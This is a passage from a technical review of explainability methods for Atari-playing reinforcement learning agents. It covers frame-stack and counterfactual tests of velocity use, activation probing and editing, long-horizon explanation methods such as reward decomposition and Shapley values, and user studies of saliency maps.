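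The falling ball from the earlier example provides a test. Its newest position is (52, 39), and it will reach the agent's side of the screen at a height of 57, counting down from the top. If the agent's paddle is at a height of 45, the ball is now above the paddle but will arrive below it. An agent that moves towards the ball's current height will go up, while one that predicts the ball's path will go down.

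The table gives the ball's position in each image of the original stack and of four altered versions.

| Stack | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 30) | (44, 33) | (48, 36) | (52, 39) |
| Frozen | (52, 39) | (52, 39) | (52, 39) | (52, 39) |
| Reversed | (52, 39) | (48, 36) | (44, 33) | (40, 30) |
| Older images shuffled | (48, 36) | (40, 30) | (44, 33) | (52, 39) |
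| Game reset, ball rising | (40, 48) | (44, 45) | (48, 42) | (52, 39) |

### Freezing, reversing and shuffling the frames

Freezing the stack means copying the newest image into all four slots, which keeps every object in its latest position and removes all movement between images. If a Pong agent goes down for the original stack and up for the frozen one, motion probably mattered. But the paddles freeze too, so the agent might have been using the opponent's movement rather than the ball's. The network might also be reacting to an unfamiliar input, since a ball in play never stays still in Pong.

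If the action stays the same, the agent may still use motion. The ball's position and velocity often call for the same move, and a single image can contain hints of direction, such as the smear that preprocessing leaves behind the ball.

Reversing the order of the images puts the ball at (40, 30) in the newest one, so the reversed stack differs from the original in both the ball's velocity and its position. A better comparison is with the stack that the agent received three decisions earlier, which has the same newest image as the reversed stack. If the ball flew straight throughout, these two stacks show it reaching the same place from opposite directions. However, reversal also makes the paddles appear to move backwards, and in Breakout a destroyed brick may reappear.

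Shuffling the three older images while leaving the newest in place helps to separate two reasons an agent might use older images. An agent that uses them to measure movement needs them in the right order, while order should matter less if the agent uses them to see objects that flicker out of the newest image. But shuffling also makes the ball jump back and forth in a way the game would never produce, so a changed action is weak evidence that the agent uses velocity.

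### Sending the ball in from another direction

In a stronger test, the experimenter changes the game's state so that the ball will pass through (40, 48) moving right and up, and keeps the agent's paddle at 45. The game then runs until the ball reaches (52, 39). Changing the velocity only at the last moment would not work, because the older frames in the stack would still show the original path.

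The rising ball will arrive at a height of 21, above the paddle. The expected actions depend on what the agent uses.

| What the agent responds to | Falling ball | Rising ball |
|---|---|---|
| The presence of a ball | Some action | The same action |
| The ball's newest height relative to the paddle | Up | Up |
| The ball's oldest height relative to the paddle | Up | Down |
| The height at which the ball will arrive | Down | Up |

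A switch from down to up would therefore indicate that the agent uses velocity, whereas an agent that only steered towards the ball's position in the oldest frame would switch from up to down.

Shifting the ball's whole path up or down gives a more precise result. If y is the ball's newest height and v its vertical velocity, a ball six decisions away will arrive at y + 6v. An agent that predicts this correctly should switch from up to down when a falling ball's newest height passes 27 and when a rising ball's passes 63. An agent that ignores velocity should switch at 45 in both cases. Switching at 39 and 51 would suggest that the agent predicts only about two decisions ahead.

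The opponent's paddle can still mislead the experimenter, because it moves down with the falling ball and up with the rising one, and some agents rely on it. Testing all four combinations of ball path and paddle movement would show which of the two the agent follows. The newest images in the two stacks may also differ slightly in their smears, which the experimenter can fix by pasting the same newest image into both. An agent that still has plenty of time may have no reason to move yet, so the test works best when the ball is close enough that waiting would lose the point.

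Testing recurrent agents takes more care because their memory may cover more than four frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* warns that repeated interventions would not work well on such agents, since they can remember earlier interventions.

### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have frozen, reversed or shuffled the frames given to a trained Atari agent and measured its actions, or to have used matched ball paths like those above. A few experiments have done something similar.

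Hausknecht and Stone tested DQN agents and recurrent agents, all trained on nine normal games, with randomly blanked frames. Both lost much of their score, but the recurrent agents kept more of theirs at every level of blanking. The researchers plotted only the average across the nine games, so the graph does not show whether scores fell most in games that depend on velocity. A blank frame also hides where things are, so the loss cannot be attributed to missing motion alone.

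*Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) removed frame stacking before training. The agents still received their past actions but failed completely in Boxing and Breakout. In Kung Fu Master their scores fell only slightly, possibly because enemies face the way they are moving, so a single frame shows their direction. These results show which games are hard to learn from one frame, but not how an agent trained on a full stack uses it.

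Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) came closest to a velocity test in *ToyBox*, which reimplements Atari games. They trained one Breakout agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million, changed the ball's launch angle, and ran 30 single-life trials per angle. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a fuller account, used 72 angles, 5° apart.

Neither agent could score from a horizontal launch, because the ball bounces sideways forever. From the other angles, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 trials. It had more trouble with vertical launches, sometimes keeping the ball bouncing up and down in the centre without making progress.

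The agents evidently coped with ball directions they may never have seen in training, but an agent could do that without using velocity, by keeping the paddle under the ball. An agent's next few actions could show whether it follows the ball or predicts its path, but its score over a whole life cannot. Researchers could use ToyBox to run the matched-path test in Breakout.

### Generated counterfactual states

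A researcher can train a network to generate altered inputs instead of designing them by hand. A counterfactual state is an input that differs as little as possible from the original but leads the agent to choose a different action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that produce such states. Three use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce outputs that cause a second network, the discriminator, to make errors.

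The earliest of the three comes from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They split a trained agent into two parts. The first turns the input s into 256 numbers, z, and the second turns z into action probabilities, π(z). They then trained four more components:

- An encoder E compresses the current frame into 16 numbers.
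- A discriminator D tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers. The encoder learns to prevent this, so its output should describe the scene without revealing the action.
- A generator G redraws the frame from the encoder's output and the action probabilities.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder compresses z into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Small changes to these 128 numbers are more likely to produce a realistic z than changes to z itself.

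The training objective, averaged over recorded frames, is to minimise

L = ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖² + ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖² − λH(D(E(s))) + L_W.

The terms measure the error in the redrawn frame, the discriminator's error, the discriminator's uncertainty H (weighted by λ), and the autoencoder's loss. To make a counterfactual for an action a′, the method starts from the autoencoder's version of z and searches for a nearby point that gives a′ a higher probability. The generator then redraws the frame using the new probabilities.

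The agent receives four frames, but the encoder and generator process only the current one, so the method cannot show a change in velocity alone. If the agent would move up only because the ball was rising, the generator would have to represent this by changing something else, such as the ball's position.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) simplified the design in *GANterfactual-RL*. They grouped recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trained StarGAN, an existing type of GAN, to translate frames from one group to another, much as similar networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. The generator is trained to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real and as belonging to the desired action, and that can be translated back into the original.

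This method also produces a single frame, which the researchers copied into all four slots of the agent's input, so every test input was a frozen stack. The agents chose the intended action for 46% to 70% of the generated frames, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. When an agent chose a different action, the cause could be a poorly generated frame or the loss of motion. Copying the original frame into all four slots as well, and checking whether the agent still chose its original action, would help to separate the two causes.

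Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) criticised this repetition in *SAFE-RL* and trained a generator to produce all four greyscale images, plus a colour version of the newest. Their objective includes the term −log π(a′ | s′), which is small when the agent gives the desired action a′ a high probability for the generated stack s′. The discriminator compares generated stacks with real ones, so it can penalise implausible motion, but the objective does not enforce the game's physics.

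In Pong, the generated stacks produced the intended action 94% of the time for a DQN agent and at least 99% of the time for two actor-critic agents. In Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, they did so 39% to 57% of the time.

Another term in the objective discourages changes outside the bright areas of a saliency map m:

‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁.

The same map applies to all four images. To make the falling ball rise, the generator would have to draw it at (40, 48) in the oldest image. If the map is dark there, the objective penalises the change that would show whether the agent uses velocity. In the Pong example that Samadi and colleagues describe, the generator added a ball closer to the paddle, and the agent switched from down to up. That edit changes the ball's position, so it does not isolate motion. A generator that kept the newest image fixed and redrew only the older three would better test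 whether the agent uses motion.

Even when the frames in a stack are consistent with each other, the agent's action can change for the wrong reason. Olson and colleagues point out that an agent may assign a high probability to the desired action when shown an image that clearly did not come from the game, or one with changes too small to see.

### Reading velocity from the network's activations

All the tests so far alter the input. A probe looks inside the network instead. It is a simple model that predicts some property of the game from the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. To probe for vertical velocity v, a researcher records the activations h for many stacks, fits

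v ≈ w · h + b,

and checks the predictions on new stacks. The usual measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.

The correct answers can come from the console's memory. Anand and colleagues published labels for the memory's contents in 2019. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports that these labels cover six variables in Pong, 10 in Breakout and 14 in Space Invaders. Subtracting the ball's successive positions gives its velocity.

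*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next screen. For the ball's position in Pong, linear probes reached an R² of 0.97 and 0.98. In Breakout, the best results were no higher than 0.85. A probe of the raw pixels scored −1.31, so the models had made the position much easier to read. A velocity probe would need an extra check, because some velocities are more common in some parts of the screen and the probe could partly predict velocity from position. Testing it on matched paths with the same newest image would rule this out.

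A successful probe also does not show that the network learned to represent velocity during training. Norton gave the convolutional layers of Pong agents random weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained only the later layers. Two of three comparable agents averaged more than 18 points out of a possible 21, so the random layers must have preserved enough information for strong play.

Even if a probe can read motion from an agent's activations, the agent may not use that information to choose its actions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to play a game of Xs and Os. A probe could always read whose turn it was from the model's activations. But when the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that represented the turn, the model never switched between X's and O's moves, whatever layer or strength they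 used. Very large pushes in random directions did disrupt its output, so the edits were reaching the computation. The model therefore represented the turn along a direction that did not determine its move.

### Editing the activations

To find out whether an agent uses a represented velocity, a researcher can change the representation and see whether the action changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares two ways to do this. Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe has found:

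h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing an activation tests whether the agent needs the information it carries. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with its value from another input, which tests whether the information in that value is enough to produce the agent's behaviour on the other input.

The two ball paths suit patching well because their newest images match, so any difference between their activations comes from the older images. Suppose w has length 1, and w · h is 3 for the falling ball and −3 for the rising ball. Replacing h with h − 6w changes the probe's output to "rising" while the input still shows a falling ball. If the agent then switches from down to up, the component of h along w can control its choice.

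Copying the whole layer would prove nothing, because every later result in a feed-forward network would then match the result for the rising ball. The experimenter should also check that a position probe still reads 39 after the edit and that random edits of the same size do not cause the same switch.

Removing a single direction from an agent's activations may not be enough to test whether it uses velocity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to change the direction of motion represented in video models. Editing one to five activation directions still left an average error of more than 50 degrees, while editing 20 reduced it from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. If an agent stores velocity in a similar way, removing one direction could leave most of the information intact and make velocity look unused. The researchers measured success with a separate probe, not with behaviour,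 so their result is about what the models represent.

The choice of edit can also affect the conclusion. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model, used six kinds of intervention because earlier work had shown that different replacement values can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

Such edits have worked in models related to game-playing. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions in Breakout, and for every property the size of the shift correlated with the change in the model's predictions at 0.96 or higher. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar test on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in Othello, in which researchers edited the activations so that a probe would read a different board, then examined the effect on the network's next move. But IRIS predicts future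 screens, and Othello-GPT receives a list of moves, so neither result shows how an Atari policy uses a moving ball.

Norton did intervene on Atari policies, but more crudely. Setting every active unit in one layer to zero reduced all the Pong agents to −21, the worst possible score. In the fully trained agents all 64 units were active, so the test removed the whole layer. Everything the agent sees passes through that layer, so the result was almost inevitable. It shows that the agents need some information from the screen, but not which information. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited only the ball's velocity inside a trained Atari policy and measured the next action.

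## Can a map of one decision explain behaviour that unfolds over many?

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel by sending the ball to the same part of the wall until a gap opens. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, destroying bricks in quick succession. The wall is six bricks thick and each hit removes one brick, so a tunnel takes at least six hits. If each round trip of the ball lasts three seconds, the agent makes about 270 decisions before the ball can get through, each based on a stack of frames that covers a fifth of a second.

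Time affects the agent's behaviour in three ways, and a map of the current input covers only one of them directly.

| Dependency | Example in Breakout | What a map of the current input covers |
|---|---|---|
| The past inside the stack | The ball's last four positions, which give its velocity | The pixels themselves |
| The past in a recurrent agent's memory | The ball's path before the current frame | Nothing, because the memory stays fixed |
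| The future that an action leads to | Bricks that the ball destroys after the tunnel opens | At most, the pixels that affect the network's estimate of future reward |

A recurrent agent's policy is π(a | xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current input and hₜ₋₁ is the memory from the previous step. A plain four-frame agent has no such memory. For a recurrent agent, an input map varies xₜ while holding hₜ₋₁ fixed.

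Expected future rewards affect the agent's present action because training adjusted the network's weights according to what followed similar actions in earlier games. The future rewards themselves cannot cause the action. A map of a Q-value can show which pixels raise the network's estimate of future reward, but not which future events the estimate reflects.

### Why a saliency video does not show a plan

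A saliency video shows one map for every decision in an episode, so it might seem to reveal the agent's plan. But the probability of an episode depends on the game as well as the policy:

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) describes how the game responds to an action. The video covers only the factors that contain π.

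Suppose an agent usually hits the ball with one edge of its paddle, which sends the ball towards the left. It will eventually dig a tunnel there, even if nothing in its network represents a tunnel. Each map in the video could correctly highlight the ball and the paddle without showing why the tunnel appeared.

The video can also make the agent seem more consistent than it is. Successive stacks share three of their four frames, so the maps will often change gradually whether or not the agent has a plan. The recurrent agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* received single frames, but the wall barely changes from one frame to the next, so dozens of maps that mark the same part of it are closer to one observation than to dozens.

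The reason for an action can also lie outside the input. With a discount factor of 0.99, a brick destroyed 270 decisions from now adds 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 0.07, to the return, and the network's estimate for a shot to the corner might include many such bricks. Or training may have strengthened these shots because they earned rewards in earlier games, and the network may simply repeat them. The same map could fit both explanations, but in the second, the rewards that led the network to favour the shot came during training and are not visible on the screen.

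### Measuring what a recurrent agent remembers

An agent's memory cells have no spatial layout, so researchers cannot blur one area of them as they can with the screen. The memory test in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, described earlier, therefore shrank all the cell values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, but the researchers warn that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. The pattern in Space Invaders was unclear.

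Shrinking the current frame's features by 1% at the same steps would help check this. If both effects rose and fell together, the peak would indicate a sensitive moment rather than a special role for memory.

The test also produces only one number per step, so it cannot show what the agent remembers. For a small change, the shift in an action's logit is approximately

Δz ≈ −0.01 · Σᵢ cᵢ · ∂z/∂cᵢ,

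where cᵢ is the value of memory cell i. Suppose one cell contributes +2 to the sum and another contributes −2. The shift is then zero, although the agent may depend heavily on both cells. A small effect therefore does not show that the memory is unimportant.

A researcher could blur a frame from n steps ago, replay the recorded frames through the network, and measure the change in the current logits. The resulting map would show how the old frame affects the current decision through the network's memory. It would leave out the frame's effect through the game, because the replay uses the recorded later frames even if the blur would have changed an earlier action and therefore every frame after it.

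Another approach is to build an agent whose memory is easier to inspect. George (2021) tried this in a master's thesis, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*. The first agent, which used recurrent attention, failed to learn the long-term dependencies in Breakout and Pac-Man. George then used a Transformer, a network that calculates attention weights over past inputs. It learned both games, and its attention could be plotted over 100 frames. But the network compressed each frame into a single list of numbers, so the weights could show when something relevant had happened but not where on the screen. A design that combined attention over space and time also played well, but George judged that its maps did not explain the agent's actions well enough. A final design, which divides frames into patches, produced better maps.

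### Training masks on whole episodes

In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Shi, Huang and colleagues try to explain sequences of actions by training a second network to produce the maps. They adapt Granger causality, an idea from economics in which one series counts as a cause of another if the first helps to predict the second. In their version, part of the input counts as a cause if removing it moves the agent's actions further from the best possible ones.

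Nobody knows the best possible actions in an Atari game, so the researchers cannot directly measure how far an action is from the best one. But by the triangle inequality, removing a feature cannot increase that distance by more than it changes the action. They can therefore look for features whose removal leaves the agent's output almost unchanged, and treat the remaining features as the causes.

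1. They record 10,000 episodes of the agent's play, each 64 steps long.
2. For each input xₜ, the second network produces a mask g(xₜ) with values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the input by the mask dims or removes everything outside the highlighted areas.
3. They train this network to minimise

Σₜ γᵗ [D(π(x′ₜ), π(xₜ)) + α|V(x′ₜ) − V(xₜ)|] − β Σₜ ‖1 − g(xₜ)‖₁,

where x′ₜ is the masked input and D is a distance between the two sets of action probabilities. The first sum keeps the agent's actions and value estimates close to the originals. The second rewards the network for removing as much as possible, and α and β set the balance.

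Each image in the stack gets its own mask. In one driving scene, the masks highlighted cars in the two newest images and, more faintly, in the older ones. Shi and colleagues warn that a mask's brightness shows only relative importance and depends on β, so an older image with a faint mask may still matter.

When the agent saw only the highlighted features, its average score over seven episodes was at least as high as with the full input. Masks trained on isolated decisions also preserved the score, but the episode-trained masks kept the agent's actions and value estimates closer to those of normal play. The researchers also trained new agents on only the pixels each method selected. In Enduro, these agents scored 2,903 with the episode-trained masks, 2,369 with SARFA, 1,741 with local blurring and 819 with gradients. The selected pixels are therefore useful for learning the game, but a new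 agent may use them differently from the original one.

The objective is less long-term than it seems, because for a feed-forward agent each term depends on a single recorded stack. The sum is therefore a weighted total of one-step errors, and it never includes the new situation that a different action would have led to. If γ is 0.99, the weights fall only from 1 to 0.53 over 64 steps, so the decisions count fairly equally. The masks explain actions, and computing them requires recorded play and access to the network but no model of the game. The better evidence about long-term behaviour comes from letting the masked agent keep playing.

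### Masking old frames when the agent also has a memory

Shi and colleagues also hid part of the content of selected images in the stack and measured the effect on the agent's score. Hiding content in any one of the three older images made little difference. Hiding it in the newest image lowered the score more, and hiding it in the newest three or all four made the score nearly collapse. When they hid content in the three older images but left the newest intact, the score fell much less.

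The agent may still rely on motion despite the last result, because it has a recurrent layer as well as a frame stack. Each newest image was still intact when it arrived, so the agent could have carried its contents forward in memory. Repeating the test on a feed-forward agent would rule out this possibility.

In another comparison, recurrent agents performed badly when they received one frame per step and improved with longer stacks. A feed-forward agent with a full stack did not perform significantly worse than a recurrent agent with the same stack. Shi and colleagues conclude that recurrence alone is not enough for good performance in visual tasks. This conclusion is too general, because the recurrent agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* received single frames and still exceeded human scores in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Recurrent networks can learn to remember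 motion, although they evidently do not always do so.

### Behaviour as a choice among actions

In *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) aim to explain "behaviour", by which they mean the agent's choice among all its actions in one state rather than what it does over many steps.

1. Use an ordinary attribution method to score each feature of the input for every action.
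2. Label each feature with the action for which it has the highest score.
3. Count the labels within a distance λ of the player. The most common label is the predicted action.

The λ-alignment is the proportion of states in which this prediction matches the agent's choice. Suppose three pellets west of Pac-Man are all labelled "west" and a ghost to the north is labelled "south". The method predicts west by three votes to one, although one ghost may matter more than several pellets.

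Chen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on a simplified Pac-Man, in which a DQN received a grid of object positions instead of pixels. They counted votes separately for each type of object in 7,419 states. Removing one feature at a time predicted the agent's moves better than gradient-based methods, which sometimes did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

For ghosts, alignment peaked at a distance of about two squares. The researchers take such peaks to show how far the agent can "see" into the future. But λ measures distance on the board, not time. An agent that dodges a ghost two squares away might be predicting the next ten moves or reacting by simple reflex.

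The same measure can track learning. An agent that never won already aligned its moves with ghosts almost as well as stronger agents did, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned to survive before it learned to win. To explain an action, their method requires a way to locate features and measure their distance from the player, but no model of how the game responds.

### Sharing out the return

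Shapley values can also share out the agent's actual expected return, which, as discussed earlier, requires hiding information from the policy. For an agent that can see only some features, C, of its state, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* defines the policy as

π_C(a | s) = E[π(a | s′) | s′ has the same visible features as s].

Under π_C, the agent behaves as it does on average across the states it visits that look the same to it. This avoids giving the network a blank or blurred input that it never received in training. A local explanation uses π_C only in the state being explained, while a global one uses it in every state.

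A small grid world shows why explaining the return an agent actually receives differs from explaining its value estimate. The agent can be in any of four squares, with expected returns of 8, 8, 9 and 9, and it always moves north. If it doesn't know its position, the predicted return is the average, 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the value estimate. But the agent would move north and receive 8 even without knowing the row, so the row contributes nothing to the actual return.

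Information can also reduce performance when other information is missing. In a taxi game, the agent has to collect a passenger before driving to a destination. If it sees the destination but not the passenger's location, it is more likely to drive to the destination too early. In one such state, the destination had a negative Shapley value.

In Breakout, a local explanation might make almost everything look unimportant. If the agent could not see the ball for one decision, it would usually have time to correct its mistake at the next one, a fifteenth of a second later. The next stack would also contain three of the frames that had just been hidden. A global explanation would show that the ball is essential, but not when it matters. To study a tunnel, a researcher might use a span between the local and the global, hiding the gap in the wall for the few hundred decisions it takes to dig through.

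The amount of computation is another obstacle, because a four-frame stack has 2²⁸²²⁴ subsets of pixels. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains networks to estimate both the effect of hiding features and the resulting Shapley values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the estimates for returns had a mean squared error below 0.01. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but that test explained actions rather than returns, and there were no exact values to check the results against.

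Explaining returns this way requires new play under the altered policy or recorded play that covers the relevant situations. Recorded play made training faster in the small Mastermind game, but it helps little if it omits the states the altered policy would reach. The Shapley values Qian and colleagues calculated for Atari agents also explain actions, not returns.

### Finding the decisions that mattered

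*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the moments in an episode that determined its result. It trains a second network that, at each step, either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. This network is trained to replace as many actions as possible without changing the expected total reward. The critical steps are those at which the agent has to keep control.

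In Breakout, random movements usually do little harm while the ball is rising, but they can lose a life when the ball is about to reach the paddle, so the method should mark those steps as critical. It needs an environment in which researchers can replace the agent's actions and keep playing. It explains an episode's return in terms of time steps, not pixels, but a researcher could use it to choose which decisions to examine with a saliency map.

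A step that started something important may still not count as critical. If the agent could begin its tunnel on any of several returns, randomising its actions around the first would barely change the result, because it could begin on the next one. The method measures whether the result depends on the agent's control at a given step, not how the result came about.

### Splitting the reward into parts

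Reward decomposition addresses the future more directly. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful components and train the agent to predict each one separately. The Q-value is then the sum of the components:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, one can compare Q_c(s, a) with Q_c(s, b) for each component c. Suppose a Breakout agent has separate predictions for the upper and lower halves of the wall, and moving left would send the ball towards a half-finished tunnel.

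| Source of reward | Left | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks in the lower three rows | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Bricks in the upper three rows | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Total | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.2 |

The network predicts some loss of reward from the lower rows and a larger gain from the upper ones. This fits the claim that the agent values the tunnel. A saliency map of the total Q-value could not show this trade-off. A map of the upper-row component might also show whether the gap in the wall affects that prediction. However, the numbers are only the network's estimates, and they do not show how the agent would reach the upper bricks.

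The method explains an action in terms of expected returns. Beechey and colleagues list it among methods that use knowledge about the environment, in this case how to divide the reward into useful parts. The predicted returns for all the parts must also be based on the agent's overall policy. If each prediction were based on a policy that later pursued only that part of the reward, their sum would describe a future in which the agent followed several policies at once. An existing DQN outputs only total Q-values, so a researcher would have to retrain it or fit separate predictors to its play.

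### Tracing an action back to training

None of these methods identifies the earlier games that gave an agent its habits. A method developed by Hu and colleagues (2025) partly does, according to *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining patterns of behaviour. The method estimates which training records most increased the agent's tendency to take a certain action in a certain state, or which most improved its overall performance. It can also identify records that harmed performance, and removing these can speed up learning.

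The method considers only the records collected for a single round of PPO training. It would therefore leave out most of the history of a tunnelling habit that developed over many rounds.

*BXRL* proposes replacing the single action with a measure m(π), a number that describes whichever behaviour is being studied. For Breakout, m could be the proportion of shots that the agent sends to the same part of the wall, and the method would look for the training records that increased it. *BXRL* argues from the structure of the calculation that this substitution is feasible, but does not implement it.

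## Do the maps help people judge or predict an agent?

A map can help people without being faithful to the agent's network. If someone drew a circle around the ball by hand in every frame of a Pong video, a newcomer might follow the game better, although the circles would contain no information about the network. A faithful map can also be useless, for instance if it marks dozens of spots and changes 15 times a second.

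User studies compare people who saw an explanation with people who did not, and the result depends on the task. Researchers have asked people to pick the more reliable of two agents, predict an agent's next move, describe its strategy, or solve a puzzle using the map as a guide.

### Picking the more robust agent

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports a survey of 31 students about two Breakout agents. One agent had learned to read the hint pixels described earlier, while the control agent had to rely on the game itself. The students watched videos of both agents and answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

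| Which agent is more robust? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Hint-pixel agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

The result is based on a net change of seven students. All of them saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may explain part of the change. The paper reports only totals, not how many students switched in each direction. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the probability would be about 7%.

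The students' comments suggest that the maps mattered. Those who changed their minds generally explained that the first agent attended mainly to "the green dots". But reliance on hint pixels is an easy fault to spot, because a good player does not need them. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle would be a harder test, because their maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect of a good player.

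### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people, using a Ms. Pac-Man agent that received four frames per decision. In the first task, people watched a five-second clip twice and then judged whether three map frames belonged to it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

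In the second task, each clip stopped just before Pac-Man chose a direction. Half the people then saw three screenshots and half saw the matching object maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

Results for individual clips varied much more. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. In another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better. The maps did not show the maze or clearly identify the objects, so each group had information that the other lacked. Testing a third group with the maps laid over the screenshots would have shown whether the maps add anything to the screenshots alone.

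Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent attacks one of four quadrants at each decision point. The agent's network received seven layers of information about the current state, such as the objects' health, but no earlier frames. One group saw only the agent's actions and their results. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing the predicted reward of each type (the reward decomposition described earlier), or both.

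At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's attack before seeing its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. No group improved with practice. At three of the decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group's accuracy exceeded the 25% expected from guessing.

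Olson and colleagues chose not to use a prediction task in their Atari study because agents can succeed in ways that people find unintuitive. A person may therefore understand part of an agent's behaviour and still guess its next move wrongly.

### Describing a strategy

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe how the agent made its decisions, and scored the answers against a list of correct ideas. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, they found a clear benefit from reward bars (p = 0.012) and a weaker one from saliency maps (p = 0.086).

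The maps and the reward bars may have helped people notice different things. The agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, and all eight people who noticed this had seen the reward bars. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, ten had seen the maps. This is weak evidence for the maps, because about half of all participants saw them, so we would expect seven or eight of the fifteen by chance.

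*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 study with the same four conditions, in which reward decomposition improved understanding but may have overloaded some people. The 2020 study may be a fuller report of the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether choosing which moments people see matters more than adding a map to those moments. They recruited 133 people online and showed them short videos of three DQN agents playing Pac-Man. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

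Some people saw five moments chosen at random from each agent's play. Others saw five chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which ranks each state by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values and leaves out near-duplicates. A large gap means the network estimates that any other action would lead to much less reward. Half the people in each group also saw saliency maps made by a form of relevance propagation.

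People then selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and chose which agent in each pair they would want to play for them.

| What people saw | Average score for choosing objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.5 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, showing people important moments instead of random ones significantly improved both results. Adding maps made no significant difference to either, although their effect was close to significant when people chose an agent after seeing random moments (p = 0.062). The paper also describes two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 people, in which summaries of important moments helped people pick the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents.

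The maps may have helped people write better descriptions of the agents. Among people who saw important moments, the average score for written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

The scoring of the object task may have put the maps at a disadvantage. Nobody knew for certain which objects each network used, so the researchers based the correct answers largely on the agents' rewards. But an agent rewarded for eating power pills might choose most of its moves based on the walls and pellets around Pac-Man. A faithful map would then lead people away from the answer scored as correct. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may not have attended directly to their goals.

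### Chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map or with one of three kinds of map explaining a chess program's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Squared-change maps from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
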